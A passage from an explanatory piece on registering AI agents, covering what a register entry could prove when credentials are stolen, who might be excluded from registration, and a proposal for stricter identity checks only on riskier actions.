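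A register can also point to the wrong person. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system* reports that Estonia's data protection regulator has questioned what an entry in the draft register could prove. If someone steals an agent's credentials, the entry will lead to the victim. Even a genuine code shows only whose agent acted, and Teige considers who authorised the action a harder question.

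Some people would find it harder to register than others. Undocumented migrants have had trouble getting SIM cards in countries that require registration, and they could have the same trouble with agents if important services accepted only registered ones. A scheme that registers companies could leave out people who build an agent for themselves. Hadfield and colleagues add that people who don't use agents may have to keep proving they are human. Disabled people whose software types for them could find this harder on websites that judge visitors by how they type.

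Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter checks only for riskier acts. This would reduce these drawbacks, since an agent could still look up train times anonymously. But an agent can look harmless until it causes harm, and if it has never had to identify itself, its victim will be no better off than Hugging Face was.
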